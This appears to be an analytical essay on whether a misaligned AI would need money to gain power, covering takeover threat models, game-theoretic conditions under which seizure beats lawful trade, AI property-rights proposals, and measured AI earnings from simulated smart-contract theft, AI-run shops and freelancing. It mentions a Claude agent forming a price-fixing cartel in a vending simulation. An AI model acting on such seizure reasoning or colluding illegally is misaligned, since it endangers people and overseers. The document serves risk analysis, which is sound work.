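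How much money the AI would need depends largely on how many human workers it still needs, so automation can make money less of an obstacle long before it makes people unnecessary. At the $40,000 a year that Forethought gives for a US manual worker, ten million people would cost $400 billion a year, more than any thief could quietly collect. A thousand people would cost $40 million, which is less than Clippy spends in an hour. Cotra pointed out that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, a few willing defectors or coerced people might be enough.

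Lee doubts that full self-sufficiency is near, putting the chance of it within twenty years below 10 per cent and his median estimate at fifty years. Cotra thinks it more likely than not within ten. Lee gives the example of a company whose simple wheeled delivery robots already worked well when he visited six years earlier. The company has grown a lot, but the robots still aren't everywhere, perhaps because repairs and human supervision reduce already thin profits. He also thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because so much of what the workers know is unwritten.

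Cotra answers that companies will train AIs on that knowledge, since chip production is a bottleneck and automating it would be profitable. A very capable AI could also learn unfamiliar jobs quickly by trial and error. Her argument is strongest for the steps that directly limit chip output, where the profits are obvious. It is less convincing for the thousands of minor suppliers upstream, where nobody has much reason to pay for the training. For those, she relies on robots becoming general enough to learn almost any job.

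Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, expects the physical stage to be much quicker. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he accepted that superintelligent systems would have little direct effect on the physical world at first, but he thought they could create a robot economy in months by converting car factories, much as governments redirected civilian industry in wartime. The comparison supports his point about speed, but wartime governments paid the manufacturers and had legal power over them. An AI would need some equivalent, such as money, authority or force.

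The boldest defence of the bypass view is that a superintelligence could skip robots and go straight to microscopic machines. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) points out that hardly anyone has worked out how long this would take. People have thought much more about how good AIs might become than about how hard particular technologies are to build. Epoch proposes choosing one technology, stating what the AIs can do, and estimating the time and resources they would need to build it.

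Epoch AI found only one public example of this kind of work, by Damon Binder, who designed a minimal solar power system and calculated that an economy with abundant robot labour could double it in weeks. This supports the view that industry could grow very quickly once the robots exist, but doesn't explain how an AI without robots would get them. Forethought suggests that robot numbers might eventually double in days or weeks, partly because fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Epoch considers comparisons with animals weak evidence, because nobody knows whether they apply to machines.

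Building a technology can take decades after the theory is worked out. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, but no rocket reached space until 1944. A superintelligence might shorten such a delay greatly by simulating designs and running many experiments at once. It would still need a laboratory for the experiments it couldn't simulate. Until it had its own, it would have to use someone else's, as Sable does when it bribes researchers and funds laboratories abroad.

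### Whether more intelligence means more power

In a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis questioned an earlier step in Bostrom's argument, that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity made humans dominant. Davis answered that much larger increases had come before humans appeared, with no such effect. A superintelligence might be to people what an elephant is to a mouse, with a much bigger brain but no comparable advantage in power.

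Someone in the reading group replied that early humans spread across the planet with only stone tools, clothing and fire, while chimpanzees did not. This suggests that intelligence can bring a large advantage once it passes some threshold. Others thought the decisive change was the ability to pass on knowledge, which let each generation build on the last. An AI could be very good at this too, since it can store and copy what it learns far more easily than people can.

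If human power comes mainly from accumulated knowledge and tools, a new superintelligence would inherit only part of it. It could read most of what people have written down, but the tools would still belong to others, so it would have to buy them, take them or get permission to use them.

Davis may be right about some domains and wrong about others. Skilled people already make fortunes in trading and software, where an AI can act directly and get quick feedback, so extra intelligence would probably pay there. It might be much less useful for seizing a country or building a factory alone. An AI with these uneven abilities would get rich before it became powerful, and it would have good reason to spend its money on things it couldn't seize or build itself.

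### What would show that the bypass is open

The clearest sign that a superintelligence could do without money would be a productive base that could maintain and enlarge itself without outside suppliers. No country has one today. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* notes that chip-making is spread across many countries, and that no country could make semiconductors alone without a massive short-term loss of productivity. An AI that wanted to do without sellers would have to bring the whole industrial chain together.

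Cotra and Lee suggest ways to measure how much AI still depends on human workers. Cotra would like someone to map AI's whole supply chain, from mines to power stations, and track how many people it still needs. She would also ask how much of the physical work robots do at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips. Lee would track how many humanoid robots there are and how cheap and easy to repair they are. If companies instead buy mostly specialised machines and keep people to load and repair them, he would take that as a sign that human workers will remain essential.

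Spending alone could be a misleading measure of how self-sufficient an AI-run industry had become. A factory complex that made 99 per cent of its own parts would need little money, but it would still stop if the few remaining sellers didn't supply the last 1 per cent. AIs would also need more than the right skills. Cotra notes that if all humans died while power stations still relied on them for maintenance, even an AI able to run everything through robots might struggle to build the robots before the electricity failed.

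The microscopic route might eventually need no mines or large factories, so counting robots could give no warning. Evidence for it would come first from detailed engineering estimates of the kind Epoch wants, and then from laboratories. The strongest evidence would be a machine that could copy itself within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen, because an AI that had one could expand without buying materials from anyone.

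## Whether lawful wealth would serve a misaligned AI better than seizure

An AI that could take what it wants might still do better to buy it. Fighting uses up resources and can fail, while a very capable system could earn a great deal by selling its work. If so, money would matter a lot to the same systems that, according to the bypass view, would do without it.

### Barnett's argument

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers, has argued in several forum posts that lawful wealth could serve a misaligned AI better than seizure. He imagines such an AI weighing the costs and benefits of two options. It can try to take over the world and steal everything, or it can get rich through lawful trade and buy what it values. For example, an AI that cared only about paperclips could work for a wage and spend it on paperclips.

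If a takeover attempt fails, people may destroy or punish the AI. Even planning one is dangerous, because a difficult plan needs many allies and any of them might reveal it. War also destroys things the winner wanted. Other AIs would have reason to resist, since they too rely on stable laws for their long-term plans. Earning money lawfully becomes a better option as the AI gets more capable, because it can charge more for its work.

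Barnett applies this even to AIs that could take over easily. He argues that the choice depends on how much better off the AI would be after a takeover than under a compromise. If an AI can lawfully get most of what it wants, it gains little by taking the rest, so even a small downside might deter it.

The argument assumes that an AI can own property, earn an income and expect to keep both. Today's law doesn't allow this, and a misaligned AI's developer will probably retrain it or shut it down on discovering its goals. An AI in that position has no lawful future to protect, so Barnett's conclusion depends on how people treat AIs as well as on what AIs can do.

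### Salib and Goldstein's game

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein model what happens when AIs have no such rights. They consider AIs of "moderate power", meaning roughly human-level systems, with wide margins on either side. These AIs can resist people, but they can't be sure of winning a fight, or of winning without heavy losses.

Each side can attack the other or ignore it. An attack is an attempt to permanently disempower the other side, so shutting down or retraining an AI counts. The table lists the humans' payoff first.

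| | AI attacks | AI ignores humans |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| Humans ignore AI | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

If the AI attacks, humans get a payoff of 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring it. If the AI ignores them, they get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 otherwise. Attacking is better for humans either way, and the same is true for the AI. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although both would get 3,000 by leaving each other alone. Salib and Goldstein say that only the order of the payoffs matters, and that the order reflects assumptions such as an advantage for whoever attacks. They acknowledge that other assumptions would produce a different game.

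Threatening to punish the AI doesn't deter it from attacking, because it already expects people to shut it down. A legal right not to be shut down doesn't help much either. The AI has little reason to trust people to respect that right, since they gain nothing by doing so. The two sides also can't rely on a contract not to attack each other, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it.

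Salib and Goldstein propose to let AIs make ordinary contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. Corporations already have these rights (Salib and Goldstein 2026, *Virginia Law Review*). An AI could then design a vaccine in return for some compute, and a court could enforce the deal. In their model, each such exchange is worth 3 to each side. A successful attack is worth 5,000 but ends trade for good. If the two sides keep trading instead, each has gained more than 5,000 after 1,667 exchanges.

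That figure leaves out discounting, which means giving less weight to later gains. Salib and Goldstein say discounting would generally just increase the number of exchanges needed, but it could also mean that no number is enough. If each exchange counts for a fraction *d* of the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3/(1 − *d*). That total exceeds 5,000 only when *d* is above 0.9994. With one exchange a day, the AI could discount the future by up to about 20 per cent a year and still prefer trade. With one exchange a month, the limit would be about 0.7 per cent a year. An AI that expected its developer to replace it soon could easily discount by more than that, because it might not be running when the later gains arrived.

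Trade is also not the only stable outcome. A side that expects an attack still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. If it thinks the other side is equally likely to attack or trade, it should choose trade only when trade is worth more than 6,000, which takes more than 2,000 exchanges. Salib and Goldstein reply that the gains could be far larger than this, and they cite evidence that trade promotes peace among people. For example, Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. But those groups had broadly similar abilities, and neither could replace the other.

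The rights could also backfire. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI might use its earnings to buy compute or weapons until it was strong enough to attack safely. They would therefore withhold rights to self-improvement, unsupervised copying and privacy, and would severely penalise AIs for trying to gain dangerous capabilities. They still expect rights to reduce the danger overall, largely because, in their model, conflict is almost certain without rights. The case is much weaker if people could keep such AIs under control for years, since rights would then give the AIs money without preventing a war.

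### When seizure pays

A simple condition combines these considerations. Let *s* be the share of the world's resources an AI expects to get lawfully, *p* its chance of seizing everything if it tries, and *c* the harm the conflict would do to the AI, measured as a share of the world's resources. Suppose the AI values resources linearly, so that twice as much is twice as good. Suppose also that it gets everything if it wins and nothing if it loses, and suffers the harm either way.

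The lawful option is then worth *s*, and seizure is worth *p* − *c*. Seizure pays when

*p* > *s* + *c*

Take a cost of 0.02, or 2 per cent of the world's resources. An AI that expects a lawful share of 0.9 should attempt seizure only if its chance of success is above 0.92. An AI that expects a share of 0.01 needs a chance of only 0.03. The numbers are invented, but they show how much Barnett's argument depends on the AI doing well under the law. An AI that expects people to shut it down has a lawful share of zero, so even a 3 per cent chance of winning would be enough. (An AI whose goals are easily satisfied would usually want better odds, because the extra resources would be worth less to it.)

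A single AI among millions would have a tiny lawful share, but it would also have little chance of winning alone. If it recruited allies, *s* and *p* would have to cover the whole group. If AIs together owned nine-tenths of everything, an uprising by all of them could gain at most the remaining tenth, which is probably too little to justify a war. A small group that could win by itself would have much more to gain, because it could also take the other AIs' wealth. Wealth spread across many AIs therefore protects people less than one would expect from the total.

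Political scientists reason about war in a similar way. *Rationalist Explanations for War*, a 1995 paper by James Fearon, starts from the puzzle that wars happen even though they waste resources and both sides should therefore prefer a settlement. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* explains that such a settlement would divide what is at stake roughly in proportion to military strength. In an example from Salib and Goldstein, a war between humans and AIs destroys 20 per cent of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both should prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more than 40 per cent.

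A settlement can break down when one side's relative strength changes. If an AI with a lawful share of 0.4 improved so quickly that its chance of winning rose from 0.4 to 0.8, the old division would no longer deter it from fighting. People who saw this coming might attack while they still could. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, expects rapid jumps in AI capabilities to cause this problem. He also expects each side to misjudge the other's chances, because AI capabilities are hard to measure. Among other remedies, he proposes measuring those capabilities better and limiting how much AIs improve.

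### Assadi's proposal

The peace Salib and Goldstein describe lasts only while AIs want to trade with people. In *The case for AI property rights* (2026), the writer Guive Assadi defends a version of the argument without that requirement. He argues that AIs with property would want to preserve the legal system because their wealth would depend on it. If they robbed people, every property owner would have reason to worry about being next.

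AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an interview by Daniel Filan, describes a world in which AIs with reasonably stable goals could refuse work, earn wages and own land or shares. They might eventually do all the useful work, while people lived on income from land and companies. Assadi compares these people to the residents of Alaska, whose property he puts at about a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could amend the constitution and take it, but this would frighten every other owner and discourage investment. He cites Soviet war communism as a warning, since industrial output fell by 80 per cent under it and the grain harvest by 40 per cent. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so confiscation doesn't explain the whole decline.

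Filan objected that Alaskans do useful work and are much like other Americans. AIs could draw a clear line between owners who still produce something and owners who don't, and rob only the second group. Assadi answered that today's productive AIs will also become obsolete when better ones appear. If they let others rob unproductive owners, they could expect the same treatment later.

That answer works only if AI progress continues and older AIs can't keep up. Filan suggested that AIs might be upgraded indefinitely, since engineers can inspect and modify them much more easily than human brains. Assadi replied that people might be upgraded too, perhaps by running as digital copies. Even if he is right, AIs could adopt a rule that protects all obsolete AIs but no humans. The rule would be safe for them if they trusted one another to keep it. Assadi's case is strongest when AIs differ widely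 and distrust one another, because excluding any group might then look like the first of many exclusions.

He also argues that property rights would give companies a commercial reason to align their AIs, because a developer would have to persuade its AIs to hand over part of their wages to cover their training and running costs. This incentive would mainly reward companies for building AIs willing to pay, which is a narrower aim than making them safe. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, the company Barnett helped to found, so their agreement is not entirely independent.

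### Why comparative advantage doesn't stop theft

Salib and Goldstein give a different reason for AIs to keep people around. They expect AIs to eventually become better than people at every valuable task, but think trade could continue because of comparative advantage, which depends on what each side gives up to do a job. In their example, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in fees, so she pays a slower accountant $300. Similarly, an AI short of chips might hire people to maintain its servers because operating robots would use computation it valued more for other work.

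This works only if people can do without whatever the AI is short of. People can live without AI chips, but they need energy. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

A more basic difficulty is that comparative advantage compares trade with no trade. It shows that both sides can gain by trading what they own, but it assumes that each side respects the other's ownership. Suppose the residents of a town do work worth $20 million a year to an AI after wages, and their land would be worth $50 million a year to it as a site for solar panels. If the AI has to respect their ownership, it can hire them or offer to buy them out. If it can ignore their ownership, evicting them is worth $30 million a year more to it than hiring them, less whatever the eviction costs, even though they still have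 a comparative advantage.

So the protection has to come from the drawbacks of taking things, such as resistance, punishment or damage to the property system. These drawbacks might be very small for a superintelligence.

### When a superintelligence stops short of taking everything

Thompson (2026) tries to answer this objection in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*. He imagines a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc, which people own. He then weakens the humans' position step by step and works out what the AI would do.

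| Situation | What the AI does instead of taking everything | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Governments can punish theft | Buys zinc | Punishing costs people less than putting up with the theft |
| The AI is too strong to punish, but people can move to a rival AI's territory | Takes a limited amount, so that people stay | The AI is patient enough |
| People have nowhere to go | Taxes them, leaving enough to keep them working | The AI is patient enough |
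| The AI has only one chance to take anything | Pays in advance for zinc that people haven't yet produced | The AI is patient enough, and people otherwise produce only what they need |

The results give limited support to the idea that lawful wealth would serve a misaligned AI better than seizure. A superintelligence that no one can punish would rather take zinc than buy it, because then it doesn't have to pay. In the second and third cases, it takes a regular share by force, much as a dictator might, and needs money no more than the dictator does.

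Whether the AI taxes people or takes everything depends on what each option yields over time. Suppose that taking everything yields 100 units of zinc in the first year and 20 in each later year, because people have lost their equipment and their reason to work. Taxation yields 60 every year. The AI gains 40 by taking everything now but loses 40 in every later year. It prefers taxation if it values each year's zinc more than half as much as the previous year's. Thompson expects a superintelligence to meet such conditions easily, since it has no natural lifespan and most of its existence lies ahead.

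The calculation changes if the AI can run the mines itself. If its robots produced 50 units a year after the people had gone, it would prefer taxation only if it valued next year's zinc at more than 80 per cent of this year's. If the robots produced more than 60, it would never prefer taxation, and looking further ahead would strengthen the case for taking everything. Thompson rules out this possibility by assuming that theft always reduces later output below what taxation would yield. He defends the assumption with comparative advantage, which brings back the earlier difficulty.

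Thompson concludes that the worst outcome happens only if three safeguards all fail: people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient. His model also needs a fourth safeguard, which is that people remain worth more to the AI alive and working than the resources they use. He discusses a self-sufficient superintelligence only briefly, suggesting that people might pay it to limit harms such as pollution. But they could pay only with something it wanted and couldn't just take.

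Money matters again in Thompson's last case, where even an AI that no one can resist has to pay for goods that haven't been produced yet. It can't steal zinc that doesn't exist, so people can refuse to produce a surplus until it pays them. But nearly everyone would have to refuse, and the AI could still take existing mines and factories or force people to work. Thompson considers enslavement and expects a patient AI to keep its slaves healthy if that made them more productive, which might avoid extinction but would not be lawful trade.

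### Losing control without a fight

Even if the lawful route works and no AI ever attacks, people could still lose control of the world, because AIs that earned and saved more than people did would end up owning most of it. Barnett accepts something like this. He thinks people could live comfortably on their investments and government welfare, even if AIs with different values came to own most things.

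A reader of *AI rights for human safety*, a forum post about Salib and Goldstein's paper, asked whether AIs with property rights would soon own everything. The reply cited the twentieth century, when manufacturing became much more productive but shrank as a share of the economy. Work that only people could do might similarly become relatively more valuable. That could support wages for a long time, but it wouldn't help much if AIs could do nearly all work well or saved a larger part of their income.

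The change could happen within a few decades. Suppose AIs started with 1 per cent of the world's wealth and their holdings grew by 30 per cent a year, while everyone else's grew by 5 per cent. They would own half of everything after about 22 years and 90 per cent after about 32. At the same conflict cost of 0.02, and if they acted together, the chance of success they would need before seizure paid would rise from 0.03 to 0.92 over the same period. War would become less attractive to them as people's share of the world shrank. (Competition could also push people out of important decisions without any AI intending it.)

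Lawful wealth can also cause serious harm. In a forum exchange, a critic asked Barnett to imagine AIs that bribed politicians to legalise heat pollution, then built factories across the ocean floor until the oceans boiled. Barnett said he would count this as violent and unlawful, unless bribery were legal and the plan involved no violence. The critic replied that the AIs could lobby legally instead. The example is extreme, but companies already lobby for rules that let them benefit at other people's expense, and much richer AIs could do so on a larger scale.

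Governments could try to keep people in control by taxing AIs heavily, but this would reduce the lawful share that gives AIs a reason not to seize power. If AIs expected a tax to cut their share from 0.9 to 0.5, the chance of success above which seizure would be their better option would fall from 0.92 to 0.52.

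## What AI systems can earn now and what it would buy

An AI can support itself only if it earns more than it costs to run. Zoellner's post made this the test of whether an escaped AI would spread or die out. Researchers and companies have since tested AI agents on simulated theft, shopkeeping and freelancing, and for some of these they have published both earnings and running costs. Most of the agents roughly broke even or lost money. But models improve quickly, and some of the best-known results come from models that are a year old.

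### Simulated theft from smart contracts

The largest sums come from a study that Anthropic published in December 2025. Xiao, Killian and colleagues measured how much money AI agents could take from smart contracts by exploiting flaws in them. They collected 405 contracts that attackers had robbed between 2020 and 2025, and gave each agent up to an hour per attempt on a simulated copy of the blockchain, so no real money was at risk.

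With eight attempts at each contract, ten models together robbed 207 of the 405, for simulated takings of $550.1 million. Because the models might have read about many of these attacks during training, Xiao and colleagues looked separately at contracts that attackers had robbed after the models' training data ended, which they put at June 2025 for Claude Opus 4.5 and March 2025 for the others. On these, Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together succeeded with 19 of 34 contracts and took at most $4.6 million. Opus 4.5 did best, with $3.7 million from 13 of the 20 contracts recent enough to test it, though about $3.5 million of that came from a single contract. GPT-5 robbed the same contract but took only $1.12 million, which suggests that finding a flaw and making the most of it are somewhat different skills.

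These takings are not profit. Xiao and colleagues already knew that all the contracts were vulnerable, so the agents spent nothing on searching through sound ones. The agents also had no competition, whereas in reality human attackers had already exploited these contracts. Each agent started with a million units of the blockchain's own currency, worth at least hundreds of millions of dollars, though many attacks may need only a small part of that. A real thief would also have to keep the coins and find a way to spend them.

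To better estimate profit, Xiao and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 newer contracts with no known flaws. They chose these from 9.4 million contracts deployed on one blockchain over six months, keeping those with published code, recent trading and at least $1,000 that an attacker could take. The agents found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in simulation. Running GPT-5 once on every contract cost $3,476, which leaves a profit of $218, or about 6 per cent, before any other expense. Even that might have been hard to collect. Somebody else recovered the money exposed by one flaw and returned it to its owners. Four days after the agents found the other flaw, a real attacker used it to drain about $1,000.

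The margin should improve as models get cheaper to use. AI developers charge by the token, a chunk of text usually a little shorter than a word. Over four generations of Claude models, the median number of tokens needed for a successful exploit fell by 70 per cent, so the same budget now pays for about 3.4 times as many successes.

Simulated takings from the recent contracts also rose from $5,000 to $4.6 million in about a year, doubling roughly every 1.3 months. That pace can't last. It would take the total past $550.1 million in nine months, which is as much as ten models managed to take from six years of recorded attacks, and to about $1.7 trillion within two years. A contract can't pay out more than it holds, and Xiao and colleagues found that takings depended mainly on how much money was in the contract, with no meaningful link to the complexity of the code. The agents already succeed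 with more than half of the recent cases, so better skills alone could not even double the number they solve. After that, higher takings would require contracts that hold more money, while owners could use the same agents to find and repair flaws first. Xiao and colleagues also expect the growth to level off.

Newer models would probably do better on the same contracts. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, tested without its production safeguards, scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, against 78.5 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitGym, a harder test, Astra scored 42.4 per cent and Sol 30.3. Both benchmarks measure whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. They don't record money, so the scores can't be converted into an income.

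### AI-run shops

AI agents have had more trouble making money lawfully. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real businesses, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop, called Project Vend, was a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payments. It lost money, partly because employees talked the AI into steep discounts. Anthropic reported that loss-making weeks largely disappeared after the project moved to Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, added better software tools and opened shops in New York and London. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* adds that legal problems and manipulation by customers continued. An office full of AI researchers, with no competing shop nearby, is also an unusual market.

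Andon Labs then moved to ordinary shops, opening Andon Market in San Francisco in April 2026, managed by Luna, an agent that runs on Claude. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), Luna received $100,000 and a corporate card, and supervised two human employees in a shop that rented for $7,500 a month. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who found the shop empty on a sunny weekday afternoon in September. The $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, and revenue was far below the cost of running the AI.

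The accounts of Luna's losses don't quite match. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which relays a New York Times report from August, says Luna was "down $62,000" after four months. That would fit SFGate's figure if $62,000 was the balance left rather than the loss. If the rent comes out of Luna's budget, five months' rent would account for $37,500 of the $40,000 that had gone by September.

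A second experiment, in Stockholm, has gone no better. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, described a café run by Mona, a Gemini-based agent. Mona set up the electricity and internet, advertised for staff and got a permit for outdoor seating. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Andon Labs thought Mona was forgetting earlier orders once they no longer fitted in its working memory. In its first month or so, the café took in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, some of it on setting up. In November, Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reported fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many of those days, Mona's token costs matched or exceeded the day's revenue, which set-up costs can't explain.

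Neither shop had a matching human-run shop for comparison, and many new shops lose money under human managers. Andon Labs also says it runs these businesses to find out where AI managers fail, not to make a profit. Still, token costs alone can use up the revenue before the shop has paid for rent, wages or stock.

Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench 2, a benchmark in which each model manages a vending machine for a simulated year under the same conditions, including difficult suppliers, late deliveries and refund requests. A model's score is its final bank balance. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had turned $500 into just over $8,000 on average across five runs, while Gemini 3 Pro ended with just under $5,500. An April list by the newsletter writer Mikhail Doroshenko seems to put GPT-5.5 third among 35 models, at $7,524. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy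 would reach about $63,000, which Epoch AI cites as a sign that even the top models have much room to improve.

When several AIs ran competing machines at the same location, Claude formed a cartel to fix prices. That would be illegal in a real business, so some of what looks like lawful earning power in a test of business skill may depend on nobody enforcing the law.

### Freelance work and trading

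Freelancing might suit an AI better than shopkeeping, since it needs no premises or stock. The broadest test of AI freelancing is the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, which uses 240 projects, worth $143,991 altogether, that human freelancers had already completed. The projects range from product design and architecture to audio and data analysis. Human experts compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and count it as a success if they think a reasonable client would accept it.

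When the benchmark appeared in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports success rates of 15.8 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 8.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.5. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, dates the improvement to July 2026 and puts the top score at 16.1 per cent. Several stronger models have come out since.

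The published budgets allow a rough estimate of profit. The average project paid $632.60, so at Fable 5's success rate, an agent that took jobs at random would earn about $100 per attempt. The testers allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of model use per project, so it would lose money if it spent the full amount. Opus 4.8 would earn about $53 per attempt and could spend up to $50. Actual spending was lower because the testers set limits that most projects would not reach. The estimate assumes that success doesn't depend on what a job pays.

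An AI could do better by taking only the jobs it was good at, but it would have to know which ones those were. The Center for AI Safety found that agents were too optimistic about their own work. An automated judge built from a leading model also approved more than twice as many of the newer models' projects as human experts did. Choosing shorter jobs wouldn't help, because success rates were no lower on projects that took people longer.

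The benchmark leaves out physical work and projects that involve dealing directly with clients. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argue that its tasks are so well defined and self-contained that even high scores would not show that AI could replace whole jobs. A real freelancer has to find clients and work out what they want. lc also points out that anyone can pay to use Fable 5, so once it can do a job reliably, other people will offer the same work for little more than the cost of the tokens.

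An AI that trades doesn't need clients. In Alpha Arena, a contest that the company Nof1 ran in October and November 2025, six models each traded $10,000 of real money in cryptocurrency derivatives for a little over two weeks. Two made a profit and the other four lost a large part of their stake. Luck could easily explain these results, and developers have since replaced all six models. The winner gained a little over 20 per cent, which was only about $2,000. A trader with little capital has to wait a long time or take large risks to make a large profit.

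The table compares takings with the cost of running the model, using the freelance estimates above.

| Activity | Model and date | Takings per dollar of model use | Costs left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching new smart contracts (simulated) | GPT-5, October 2025 | $1.06 | Losing out to rivals; keeping and spending the coins |
| Freelance projects taken at random | Opus 4.8, July 2026 | At least $1.05 | Finding clients and dealing with them |
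| Freelance projects taken at random | Fable 5, July 2026 | At least $0.67 | Finding clients and dealing with them |
| Stockholm café | Mona, November 2026 | $1 or less on many days | Rent, wages and ingredients |
| Andon Market | Luna, September 2026 | Far below $1 | Rent, wages and stock |

An escaped AI might have lower costs than these agents. Developers' token prices include a profit margin, whereas a copy on rented chips would pay only for the chips. It would have to keep them busy, though, since an idle chip costs as much per hour as a working one.

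### What the money would rent

*H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026), updated in November 2026, puts most rates for renting an H100 between $2 and $7 an hour and cites a market median near $3.39. The page belongs to Akash, a marketplace for rented chips, but its median is close to the one EconoTimes reported in October. Large cloud companies charge more. *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (IntuitionLabs, 2025), since updated, lists prepaid blocks from Amazon at $5.97 an hour. At $3 an hour, which is between October's transaction and advertised prices, renting one chip for a year costs $26,280.

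| Yearly income | H100s rented all year at $3 an hour | Copies they could run | Share of the largest AI data centre, by power | Share of four companies' planned investment in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 38 | 38 to 380 | 0.006% | 0.00014% |
| $100 million | 3,800 | 3,800 to 38,000 | 0.6% | 0.014% |
| $10 billion | 380,000 | 380,000 to 3.8 million | 56% | 1.4% |

The numbers of copies are based on Cotra's central estimate of one copy per chip and Karnofsky's assumption of ten. The largest data centre is xAI's Colossus 2, which Epoch AI put at about 946 megawatts in September 2026. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts once cooling and other equipment are included, so Colossus 2 could power about 680,000 of them. Newer chips do more work for the same power, so the table overstates the AI's share of the computing.

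The last column compares the AI's income with the roughly $725 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest in 2026. At that rate, the four companies spend $100 million in about an hour and a quarter, and $10 billion in five days. An AI with $100 million a year would have far more money than most criminals, but it couldn't outbuild the companies that develop AI.

None of the measured earnings come close to $100 million. The $218 profit from new smart contracts would rent one H100 for three days. Opus 4.6's gain of about $7,500 over a year in the vending simulation would rent one for three and a half months. The full $4.6 million from the older contracts would rent about 175 chips for a year, but an agent could steal it only once. A freelancing AI with Fable 5's success rate would have to attempt about a million average projects to take in $100 million. Clients would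 reject about 840,000 of them, and the AI would probably lose its accounts long before it finished.

A fixed income also bought less compute as 2026 went on. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), a Russian news report, cites Silicon Data figures showing that H100 rents rose from just under $2 an hour in January to nearly $3 in August. In late October, Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported a 35 per cent rise since January, based on a different data set. An AI whose income stayed the same would have been able to rent between a quarter and a third fewer chips. The oversupply that The Information described in late November may have reversed some of the rise in rents. S&P Global Energy, which is introducing daily reference prices for rented chips, points out that differences between chips, providers and contracts make costs hard to compare.

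### Signs that a system needs money less

Falling spending on the same result would be better evidence than rising income that an AI needed money less, especially if the AI had started doing work that it once had to hire people for. Rising income would not show this by itself, because an AI that earned twice as much and spent twice as much would be just as dependent on the people it paid.

The shops could show whether later models need less money for labour. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs' agents advertise jobs, interview applicants and make offers by themselves, but still employ people for physical tasks. One clerk at Andon Market said it was almost as if he ran the store while the AI had a checklist, and another said she had to "boss the boss". If a later model ran the same shop with the same sales and half the paid hours, it would need less money for labour. The count would have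 to include unpaid help, because a shop that cut its wage bill by relying more on Andon Labs' own staff would not have become more independent.

The Remote Labor Index may be a better guide to what AIs can avoid buying than to what they can earn. An AI could sell any project it can complete, but competition may drive the price down to almost nothing. Even then, an AI that needed an advertisement or a floor plan could save money by making it instead of hiring a freelancer.

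Professional services, such as preparing a company's tax returns, are a harder case. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* tests agents on 50 professional tax assignments. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passes 10.8 per cent of its attempts, and GPT-6 Astra passes 4.8 per cent. Surge sells training data to AI developers, which gives it some reason to publish tests that models fail. To pass, an agent must also meet 95 per cent of the marking criteria, so some of the failed returns may have needed only small corrections. Even so, an AI that ran a company and relied on these models would probably still need to pay an accountant.

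Spending on compute could also fall if models learned to get more from the same chips. The 70 per cent drop in tokens per exploit is an early example, although it came from developers releasing better models. It would be more worrying if a system made such savings without the developer's help.

An AI that could regularly persuade people to give it work or goods for nothing would need less money. So far, people have more often taken advantage of AIs in this way. Anthropic's employees talked their AI shopkeeper into selling at a loss, and Wall Street Journal reporters got an AI-run vending machine to give away its entire stock. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold small items for the company's staff, which shows that they can handle friendly bargaining. A harder test would be to persuade people who know they are dealing with an AI and want to keep their property.

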